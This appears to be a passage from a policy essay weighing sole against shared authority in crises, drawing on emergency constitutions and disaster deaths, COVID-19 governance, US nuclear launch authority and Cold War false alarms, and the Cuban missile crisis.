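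The scores for ease of declaration bear more directly on who should decide. Countries that required a legislature's consent did not have more deaths overall, though we would expect them to if waiting for consent caused many deaths. For earthquakes and floods, which leave the least time, a further analysis found more deaths where declaring an emergency was easier. This fits poorly with Hamilton's claim that one man acts with more dispatch. But these disasters differ from a missile warning, when no crew is already at work while the president decides. Firefighters and soldiers can usually start digging before an emergency is declared, so a slow declaration may not slow the rescue.

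Presidential democracies lost fewer lives in natural disasters than parliamentary ones, even when OECD countries were excluded. This fits Hamilton's argument for a single executive, since a president is one and a prime minister usually needs the support of a cabinet. However, a president often faces a legislature controlled by opponents, while a prime minister normally commands a majority. A presidential system can therefore have a single executive and still have more people able to block decisions. The finding supports having somebody clearly in charge of relief, but it can't show that fewer checks were the reason for the lower death tolls.

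Whether the government had declared an emergency also made no detectable difference. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that people die because of how leaders use their new powers, since the extra deaths should then be concentrated where governments declared emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that a permissive constitution changes how officials behave even without a declaration. Governments that care little about their citizens may also be more likely to have such constitutions, and would handle a flood badly whatever the constitution said. However, the estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

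### What the regression can and cannot show

Countries did not get their constitutions at random, even though earthquakes may strike regardless of politics. Countries that let leaders suspend rights may also have more corruption, worse hospitals or flimsier buildings. The equation adjusts for some of these differences, including income, but it cannot adjust for those nobody has measured.

Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether countries with frequent disasters had written stronger emergency powers because they needed them, in which case dangerous terrain would explain both the powers and the deaths. They found almost no correlation between a country's scores and the share of its people affected by disasters. That makes this explanation unlikely, but it does not rule out others, such as corruption or bad hospitals. They interpret their estimates as causal, while accepting that nobody can establish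 causality perfectly.

Controlling for the number of people affected is necessary, because otherwise a constitution would look worse simply because its country had a larger flood. But the number affected partly depends on the government. If strong powers let officials evacuate a valley before the river rises, fewer people are affected, and the equation doesn't count this as a benefit of the constitution. Censorship could bias the result in the other direction. If governments with strong powers hide more deaths than other governments do, the true link between those powers and deaths is stronger than the estimate.

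The 1,511 observations also provide less evidence than their number implies. Constitutions change rarely, so 20 disaster years in one country mostly fall under the same emergency rules. For estimating the effect of those rules, the useful sample is closer to 122, the number of countries. A better test would compare countries that changed their rules with similar countries that didn't, before and after the change. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024) is a book chapter that reports the same findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

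Using the logarithm of deaths also makes it harder to draw conclusions about catastrophic risk, because a rise from 10 deaths to 20 counts as much as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. This keeps a few enormous disasters from determining the result, which is sensible for most purposes, but those disasters matter most here. A rule that does slightly worse in ordinary floods could still do better in the worst event of the century.

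Governments ask for power to suspend rights on the ground that it saves lives, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that it did in 22 years of disasters. That is a reason to be more sceptical of such requests, even if the power did not cause the extra deaths.

### When governments break their own emergency rules

All of this assumes that the written rules affect what governments do. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, checked 853 declarations of emergency against each country's constitution and judged 115 (about 13%) unlawful. A government can break the rules by declaring an emergency it had no right to declare, ignoring the constitution during the emergency, or keeping it going past its legal end.

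Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. This makes sense if leaders break rules mainly to keep power, since a riot may threaten the government in a way that a flood usually doesn't. Evidence from floods therefore probably understates the danger of abuse in a political crisis.

Requiring more approvals for emergency powers may lead some governments to act unlawfully. Among 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries with two legislative chambers than in countries with one. A government that expects the second chamber to refuse may go ahead without asking. Feaver's "paradox of control" describes the same danger in nuclear forces. Unlawful emergencies were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds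 for declaring one, so looser rules did not prevent violations either. Both patterns are uncertain because they rest on only 97 cases.

The other 738 declarations may have been unwise or dishonest too, because a leader can comply fully with a permissive constitution and still use an earthquake as a pretext to silence critics.

### Central direction during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies over COVID-19. Much of the research since then has compared central direction with regional autonomy. That is a slightly different choice from the one between sole and joint authority. When regions can each close their own schools, authority is dispersed, but each region's decisions mainly affect its own people. Sah's argument for dividing power therefore applies, but only partly, because infected people travel between regions.

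The two most relevant recent studies reach opposite conclusions. Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared 80 countries and found that those with more powerful regions had more COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020. They argue that federal systems struggle to coordinate and carry out national policy. González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas, in *Has regional decentralisation saved lives during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared European regions and concluded that coordinated decentralisation saved lives.

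Shafi and Mallinson seem to have reported national death totals, in thousands, as deaths per thousand people. They list the United States at 351, which as a rate would mean that more than a third of Americans died. The country recorded roughly 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Their figures for Brazil (195) and India (149) look like totals too. Large countries are often federal, and they have more deaths because they have more people. Shafi and Mallinson adjusted for population density and for the share of people over 65, but not for population. If their regressions use the same figures, the link between federalism and deaths may reflect little more than population size. Dropping the three largest federal countries, as they did in one comparison, would not remove this problem.

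The European study found no significant link between regional authority and COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, from March to September 2020, in data from 177 regions. Urgency and ignorance were greatest in that period, so it most resembles the crises discussed here. The favourable result comes from 2021, when deaths from all causes rose less in countries with stronger regions. But that rise is measured against 2020, and a region that had already lost many people had less room for a further rise. A smaller rise could therefore reflect either good management in 2021 or a terrible 2020. Every Belgian region improved, for example, after Belgium had suffered one of the worst first years in Europe.

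González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas also tried to account for other ways in which countries with strong regions might differ. They used each region's area and amount of built-up land as "instruments", variables that should affect deaths only through regional authority. The estimates became much less precise, and the link stayed significant in only one of the two models for 2021. Built-up land probably affects how a virus spreads, which would disqualify it as an instrument, and a standard statistical check gave reason to doubt the instruments in both models. The researchers acknowledge that missing data and the observational design limit what anyone can conclude.

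Spain allows a comparison within one country because it changed its system during the pandemic. Under a "state of alarm", the central government imposed the same lockdown everywhere from 14 March to 21 June 2020, then kept control through common national criteria until May 2021, when the regions took over much of the management. The researchers measured the damage in quality-adjusted life years, which count the years of life lost and give less weight to years in poor health. Spanish provinces lost an average of 0.64 quality-adjusted life years per 10,000 people each week during the lockdown, 0.56 under the central management that followed and 0.51 once the regions were in charge. The decline is weak evidence for regional control, because by May 2021 doctors knew far more about the disease and many of the people most at risk had been vaccinated.

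Counting a region's legal powers can also mislead. *Decentralisation, unfunded mandates, and the regional response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 445 regions in 26 OECD countries, draws attention to regions that have duties but not the money to carry them out. Such a region might fail in a pandemic because it lacked money, but a researcher who looked only at its legal powers would blame decentralisation.

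The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined who decided what and when. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), it concluded that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Even if the true number was a fraction of that, the delay led to many deaths. The inquiry also said that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

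Central leadership was part of the problem. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on London to lead, so London's delays slowed them too. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that a toxic and chaotic culture around Prime Minister Boris Johnson made advice and decisions worse. Later in the pandemic, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, Johnson's "oscillation" and weak restrictions let the virus keep spreading. Garden Court North's barristers acted for bereaved families, so they had an interest in stressing such failings. Still, a single leader who keeps changing his mind lacks the decisiveness and speed that Hamilton expected from a single executive.

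None of this shows that a committee would have locked down sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations for Northern Ireland suggest a way to combine central direction with joint authority. The First Minister and deputy First Minister already lead the government there jointly, and the inquiry wants the authorities to consider letting them jointly direct the other ministers in an emergency. Departments would then have to follow one set of instructions, but neither leader could issue them alone. The inquiry also asks how officials would make decisions if an emergency came while power-sharing was suspended, as it has been several times when the parties fell out.

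## The US president's power to launch, and the record of false alarms

An American president who hears that missiles are coming has only minutes to decide, whereas two leaders who must agree on a lockdown can take hours. Defenders of sole authority now usually argue that there is no time for any other arrangement. But President Truman's original reason for taking control of atomic bombs, in August 1945, was to stop his own forces from using more of them. No other country had any at the time.

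### How the president came to decide alone

American airmen bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 under the July order, which let commanders drop each new bomb as soon as it was ready. The next day General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be available after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Knight-Boyle identifies this handwritten reply as the first use of the authority that presidents still hold. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, so Truman had a practical reason to pause. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman also said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

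Until then the United States had accepted a kind of joint authority, at least on paper. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against a third without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. In late 1950, after Truman said publicly that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration", British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later presidents agreed to consult allies, but always with an escape clause such as "if time permits".

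The same act moved the bombs from the army to a civilian commission. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal argued that the military should have them back. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. His fear was reasonable because the bombs had no locks, and any officer who held one could have set it off. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to use them to the president "when he considers such decision to be required."

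Truman thus replaced dispersed authority with sole authority. At the time, this created almost no risk of failing to act when needed, since nobody could attack the United States with nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union could, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to fire if they could not reach him. Later presidents withdrew that permission as communications improved. By then the main argument for sole authority had become the need to answer a surprise attack quickly, so that, as Knight-Boyle describes it, a rule meant to prevent nuclear use now also served to make it fast.

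Engineers and military planners meanwhile made it harder for officers to act alone. Permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons, date from the 1960s, but missile submarine crews were technically able to fire without outside codes until 1997, when the Defense Department finished installing an equivalent coded device. Two-person rules add another barrier. In a land-based missile crew, for example, two officers must turn their launch keys at the same moment.

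### From the satellite to the launch order

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which controls the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams then report how confident they are that an attack is under way.

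Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain provide a second check. They can detect long-range missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch. The radar check is valuable because satellites detect heat while radars bounce radio waves off objects, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But a hurried president might decide before the radar data arrives.

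If the warning looks serious, duty officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. The defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would normally join before the president. But if there appeared to be an all-out surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably connect the president at once, so the most frightening false alarms would pass through the fewest people before reaching the president.

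Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon's command centre opens a more formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. President Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it, and a former aide later compared the result to a breakfast menu. The president can choose from it, ask for something new or do nothing until the missiles land. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new aims would take too long. A president who acts within minutes is therefore mostly choosing among plans that other people wrote, though none of them can veto the decision.

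To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. The command centre converts the order into a message of about 150 characters, which includes the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews open a safe and check the message against a sealed code to confirm that it is authentic. The times below come from Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service.

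| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once |
| The president hears of it | As early as a few minutes after launch |
| Radars pick up long-range missiles | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president decides | Under 10 minutes from hearing the warning |
| The command centre sends the order | As little as 1 minute |
| American land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the crews receive the order |
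| American submarine missiles are ready | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Attacking missiles land | About 30 minutes after launch from Russia, or half that from nearby submarines |

### Where people can still object

Advisers who manage to join the conference can object at any point. The officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command are in the best position to question an order, because they can see the warning data and must refuse an unlawful command. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer with doubts should ask the president for more information rather than say "no". That advice suits a president who raises the subject of a launch unprompted, but while missiles seem to be in the air, every question uses up some of the ten minutes.

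Once the command centre has sent the launch order, there is almost no chance of an informed objection. A missile crew underground can check that the order is authentic, but cannot know why the president gave it or whether an attack is under way. Crews are trained to presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. Disobeying a lawful order can bring five years in prison in peacetime and a death sentence in war. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

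Refusal by a few crews would make little difference anyway. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews' "votes" are enough to launch them. The missiles would still launch if all six officers in three crews refused. Four officers could prevent the launch, but only if each belonged to a different crew, leaving just one crew able to vote.

The two-crew rule is a compromise between always being able to launch and never launching without an order. If one crew were enough, two rogue officers with the codes could fire the missiles. If all five had to vote, an attack that destroyed or cut off one crew would disable the whole squadron. Suppose each crew independently has a 10% chance of failing to vote. Requiring all five would then block 41% of proper orders, while requiring two would block about one in 2,200. The rule works well against rogue officers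 and enemy attack, but it gives almost no protection against a president's mistake. Even if every crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, the squadron would still launch 81% of the time.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack for training had got into the live warning system. Duty officers opened an emergency conference, missile crews received a preliminary alert, and fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations. None had detected any missiles, so the officers judged the alarm false.

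A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. The chip was in a device that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts, and it put the digit 2 where there should have been zeros. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. Officers doubted the alarm because the numbers did not fit a real attack and NORAD's own screens and sensors showed nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

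One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. About a minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. He had not woken his wife because he assumed everyone would soon be dead. Accounts differ on whether this happened in November 1979 or June 1980.

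Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. It was a tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later said he had never been sure. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away.

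The fourth alarm involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from an island off northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. This warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching and suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the incident.

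### Who prevented a launch

In three of the four cases, officers dismissed the warning before the leader had to decide, so those cases don't show whether he would have judged well. It was especially fortunate that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, didn't have to decide, because he was gravely ill with kidney failure. The 1995 case is slightly more informative, since Yeltsin heard the warning and didn't order a launch. But radar data soon showed that the warning was false, and nobody knows what he would have done if the data had stayed ambiguous until his time ran out.

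The American system is therefore less dependent on one person than the phrase "sole authority" suggests, at least when the crisis starts with a warning. Before a warning is likely to lead to a launch, sensors must support it and warning teams and senior officers must take it seriously. Any of these checks may show that it is false. They guard against a wrongful launch rather like a rule that several people must agree, and like that rule they can also slow the response to a real attack. If the five missiles in 1983 had been real, Petrov's report would have used up minutes that his leaders needed, and his reasoning would have been no help against an enemy that began with a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

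Filtering out false alarms depended on who was on duty as well as on the equipment. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he said in later interviews that colleagues with a purely military background might have reported an attack. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one officer could start or prevent a nuclear war, because a launch decision needed confirmation from several systems. That may be right, but it describes how the procedure should work, and frightened leaders might not have waited for confirmation.

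Four alarms without a launch are also too few to show that the risk was low. If each had carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would still have been about 6%. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that American systems had produced about 150 false alarms in eighteen months, four of which raised the alert level of bomber and missile crews. This is better evidence that false alarms are usually caught, but most of these were minor and cleared up early, so they provide little evidence about the rare alarm that reaches a president during a war scare.

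The record is also biased, because an all-out nuclear war caused by one of these alarms might have left no historians to study it. Anyone able to study the record would therefore find no such war in it, whether the risk had been large or small. A single missile fired by mistake, however, could have destroyed a city and left plenty of witnesses, and that has never happened. This suggests that small failures are rare, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of a mistake that would start an all-out war.

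Warning systems have improved since the Cold War, but people can still make mistakes with them. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and alerted the whole state to an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text correcting the error, longer than a missile from Russia would have needed to arrive. The military had detected nothing, so the alarm posed little danger of a launch. Knight-Boyle asks what might have happened during a crisis, when officials could have suspected that an enemy had blinded the sensors with a cyberattack. That is a real concern, because the clearest evidence that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false was that other sensors showed nothing.

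Better sensors still cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some newer weapons can change course in flight, which makes their targets hard to predict. Officials could therefore misread a launch that the sensors had correctly detected, as happened in 1995. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that officials can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never absolute certainty.

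### What people do when the warning reaches them

Leaders have rarely had to make this decision, so the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of it, called the Nuclear Biscuit. The participant plays the president, receives a warning of an incoming nuclear strike and has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the strike would destroy America's land-based missiles. The participant hears that the warning is uncertain and may be false.

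Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 in one experiment and two controlled observations, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of what the participants did and of the interviews that followed.

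Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, in her notes on an interview with Weiner, that about two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons. Kütt said in a Guardian article, reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people had chosen to escalate and very few had chosen not to respond. This is hard to reconcile with a third of participants not launching, so the exact share is uncertain, but both accounts suggest that launching was the usual choice.

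Weiner and Kütt conclude that presidents may not make the rational decision that American policy expects of them. In Weiner's account, people under pressure fell back on familiar phrases and habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. However, someone who thinks the attack is probably real, and that failing to answer would invite a worse one, could rationally decide to launch after careful thought. The more worrying finding is that so many launched although they knew the warning might be false.

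Suppose, taking the two-thirds figure at face value, that each person has a 67% chance of launching on an ambiguous warning and decides independently. Requiring two people to agree would lower the chance of a launch to 44%, and requiring three would lower it to 30%. But a majority vote of three would raise it to 74%, because majority rule reduces mistakes only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If most people would launch on a false alarm, a committee that votes by majority would be slightly more dangerous than a single president, and only a rule that made launching harder, such as unanimity, would help.

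The simulation probably overstates how often a real president would launch. Participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched to see what happened. They also lacked a president's years of contact with advisers and intelligence. But a real president would be far more frightened. Kütt's employer, the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, names Global Zero as the project's main supporter. Global Zero campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment, though it does not make the results wrong.

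A survey experiment suggests that many people would approve a nuclear strike even without time pressure. Scientific American describes a 2017 study in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked participants whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48% approved if it would kill two million. Unlike a president warned of incoming missiles, the participants were not responding to a reported nuclear attack, but the study suggests that extra minutes would not make everybody cautious. More time helps most when it lets better evidence arrive, as it did in 1979.

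### Does launch on warning cause the time pressure?

The president's deadline comes largely from the land-based missiles. They sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so the only way to keep them from being destroyed in a large attack is to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Doing so after sensors report an attack is called launch on warning. Submarines at sea do not create the same deadline, because an enemy would struggle to find them.

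William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms-control specialist, argue in their book *The Button* that this arrangement pushes presidents towards launching before they can confirm an attack. They want to end the option to launch on warning and take the land-based missiles off alert, so that the missiles could no longer launch within minutes of a president's order. In their view, retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an attack.

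Presidents are free to wait, and Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022, but the option to launch still affects their decision. A president who hears that the missiles will be lost in eight minutes faces a harder choice than one who has been told to wait for confirmation, even if both are free to launch or wait.

Weaver raises two objections to taking the missiles off alert. One is that the guidance system of the Minuteman, America's land-based missile, was designed to run continuously and often fails to restart after maintenance. Planners would not know how many missiles would return to alert or how long it would take. This is a good reason not to switch off the present missiles casually, but the problem is specific to an ageing design, and engineers could build a replacement that restarts reliably.

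His other objection is that if Russia and the United States had both taken their missiles off alert, they would race to get them ready again in a crisis. Whichever finished first might be tempted to strike before the other caught up. Keeping all the missiles on alert avoids that race. The danger is real, but its size depends on how much a country would gain by finishing first. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate loses little by finishing second. Russia depends more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States does, so its leaders might have more reason to rush.

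The race would also arise only if missiles were taken off alert. The United States could avoid it by keeping its missiles ready but giving up launch on warning, so that it no longer planned to fire them before an attack lands. But a president could abandon that policy during a crisis, whereas a missile that needs hours of preparation cannot be fired sooner, whatever the president wants.

Weaver adds that launch on warning matters mainly in a large surprise attack. In a crisis, the United States would put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, so the president would still have many other weapons if the silos were destroyed. Knight-Boyle points out that those preparations could look like a sign of attack to an enemy and increase the risk of accidents. But if Weaver is right, his argument also weakens the case for launching on warning, because the option is most valuable when there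 is no crisis, and that is when a warning is most likely to be false.

One proposal, which Dumbacher calls "decide under attack", would have the president decide promptly to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set time. The order would stand even if the president died in the attack, and the president could cancel it if no missiles landed. The silos might be lost during the wait, and Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to accept the plan because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies. These drawbacks need weighing against the considerable benefit of having time to recognise a false alarm, which officers did in well under an hour in each of the four cases described here.

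## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy had nearly a week to choose a response to the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba, whereas officers had only minutes to judge a warning in the false alarms of the Cold War. Historians can hear how he used that time because he had a hidden tape recorder. He consulted about 15 people, who became known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council) and could advise him but had no vote.

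Kennedy had meant to bomb Cuba until his advisers raised doubts, which people who favour shared decisions cite in support of their view. Those who favour a single decider cite a different point in the crisis, when he resisted generals who wanted a larger attack.

### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy heard about the missiles on the morning of Tuesday 16 October and met his advisers three hours later. By the end of that meeting he had nearly decided on an air strike against the missile sites, which he called "number one." "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, according to the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*. He left open whether to bomb airfields too and whether to invade. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to ask whether he had definitely decided against a political approach.

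Few people in the room had argued against bombing. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara insisted only that any strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire, because the bombers might not destroy them all. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a sudden strike would give the Soviet Union a better chance to back down than a public warning, which might commit it to retaliate. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to consider warning the allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first. After lunch Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to explore a peaceful solution before any strike.

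That evening the argument turned to the size of the attack, according to *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that the chiefs would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles, because they feared that surviving aircraft would attack the United States. But Kennedy thought a wider attack would make a worldwide conflict more likely and leave little argument against invading. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," he told Taylor.

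McNamara did the most that evening to slow the decision. He described a middle course that combined open surveillance of the island with a blockade to keep out further weapons, though he said it had major defects. He also told Kennedy that nobody had properly considered the consequences of any option, and asked what kind of world they would live in after the first hundred bombing sorties. He wanted the State and Defense departments to set out each plan in writing that night, with its likely results and any points on which they disagreed.

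The advisers also corrected Kennedy's facts. He wondered why Khrushchev would take such a risk, and said it was as if the United States had put a large number of missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous." Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." The United States had about 15 Jupiter missiles there, and eleven days later Kennedy used them in the bargain that ended the crisis.

His brother Robert, the attorney general, shows how far opinions moved. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls passing the president a note comparing the plan for an air strike to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The tapes from the first day record him warning that broad bombing would kill an awful lot of people. But that evening he also asked whether they should "get it over with, and take our losses", and whether they could create a pretext by staging something like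 the sinking of the *Maine*, the American warship whose loss helped to start a war with Spain. The memoir alone makes him seem a steadier opponent of force than he was.

By Thursday 18 October support was moving towards a blockade, but the Joint Chiefs still objected. *LeMay and Kennedy argue over Cuban missile crisis* describes a meeting on 19 October at which the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, called the blockade too weak and said that failing to invade would encourage the Soviet Union to move against West Berlin. The next day McNamara appears to have made the case for the blockade to the full National Security Council. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the speaker accepted that removing the missiles from Cuba would mean offering something in return, possibly the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and thought an ultimatum threatening an air attack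 was too risky. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October.

In a December 1962 broadcast (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962), Kennedy said the 15 or so people he consulted had often changed their views over five or six days. He saw an advantage in the blockade because it started at a minimum and left room for stronger steps. He did not think they would have chosen as prudently if they had been forced to act within the first 24 hours.

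Kennedy was defending a policy that had worked, which gave him some motive to praise the process behind it. But he was also admitting that his first choice had been worse than his last, and the tapes support this. Time mattered as well as dissent, because McNamara's questions on the first evening would have been of little use to a president with ten minutes to answer them.

### The offer on Turkey

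By Saturday 27 October, Kennedy was the cautious one. The previous day Khrushchev had sent him a private letter that vaguely offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second, public letter, Khrushchev now also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that the advisers were confused about which letter was the real offer, and that everyone preferred a settlement that did not look like a missile trade.

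Kennedy asked how talks with Turkey about removing the missiles were going. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the American ambassador there had called the idea "absolutely anathema" to the Turks, according to the transcript of the *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*. Several advisers worried that all of NATO would feel betrayed. Kennedy still kept returning to the trade because he expected most of the world to think it fair and did not want to go to war over missiles of little military value.

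On October 27, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without asking Moscow. ExComm had agreed earlier that week that the United States would bomb the site responsible if this happened. The document list in the U.S. State Department's *October 27, 1962* shows the Joint Chiefs discussing the lost plane together with Operation Plans 312 and 316, for an air strike and an invasion. Kennedy held off on the strike, which gave Khrushchev another night to answer.

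In the evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador and passed on two offers. The United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and it would later remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviet government kept that secret. The president had told only some members of ExComm about the second offer. Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* notes that the committee had by then lost influence as negotiations moved into private channels.

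For years, accounts of the crisis credited Robert Kennedy with a cleverer solution: accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. The historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, disputes this, citing the tapes. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, confirms from declassified records that President Kennedy made a hedged private promise about the Jupiters. The records do not show what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused. The president deserves credit for his restraint on 27 October, but nobody knows whether it would have lasted until Monday, 29 October.

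The secret promise is the best evidence in this case for letting one person decide. Kennedy probably could not have made it if he had needed the consent of all his advisers or of the Turkish government. But because the promise was a concession, a rule requiring others to agree before the president used force would not have prevented it.

### Khrushchev's gamble and retreat

Khrushchev decided to send the missiles in much the same personal way. He said in his memoirs that the idea came to him during a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962, though Garthoff cautions in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Khrushchev dictated them from memory and told the story as he wanted it remembered. On 21 May, a day after returning, he put the idea to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The notes in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) record his plan to station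 nuclear missiles in Cuba in secret and announce them afterwards, which he called "an offensive policy".

Three days later the Presidium approved the plan "entirely and unanimously", subject to Castro's agreement, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (1962). The decision was formally collective, but *Cuban missile crisis*, a history on RussianSpaceWeb, reports from Khrushchev's memoirs that only one member, Anastas Mikoyan, dared to call the plan dangerous. Khrushchev conceded that a miscalculation could lead to nuclear war but said the benefits justified the risk. The other members owed their positions largely to him, so their consent was a weak check on him.

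The missiles may not have been necessary to protect Cuba. In Latin American Studies' *Mikoyan talks*, a man who heard the plan from Khrushchev recalls being told that Kennedy would have to "swallow" the missiles once they were in place. The man himself thought six regiments of Soviet troops would have been enough to deter an invasion. If someone Khrushchev could not ignore had made a similar argument in May, it might have prevented the crisis.

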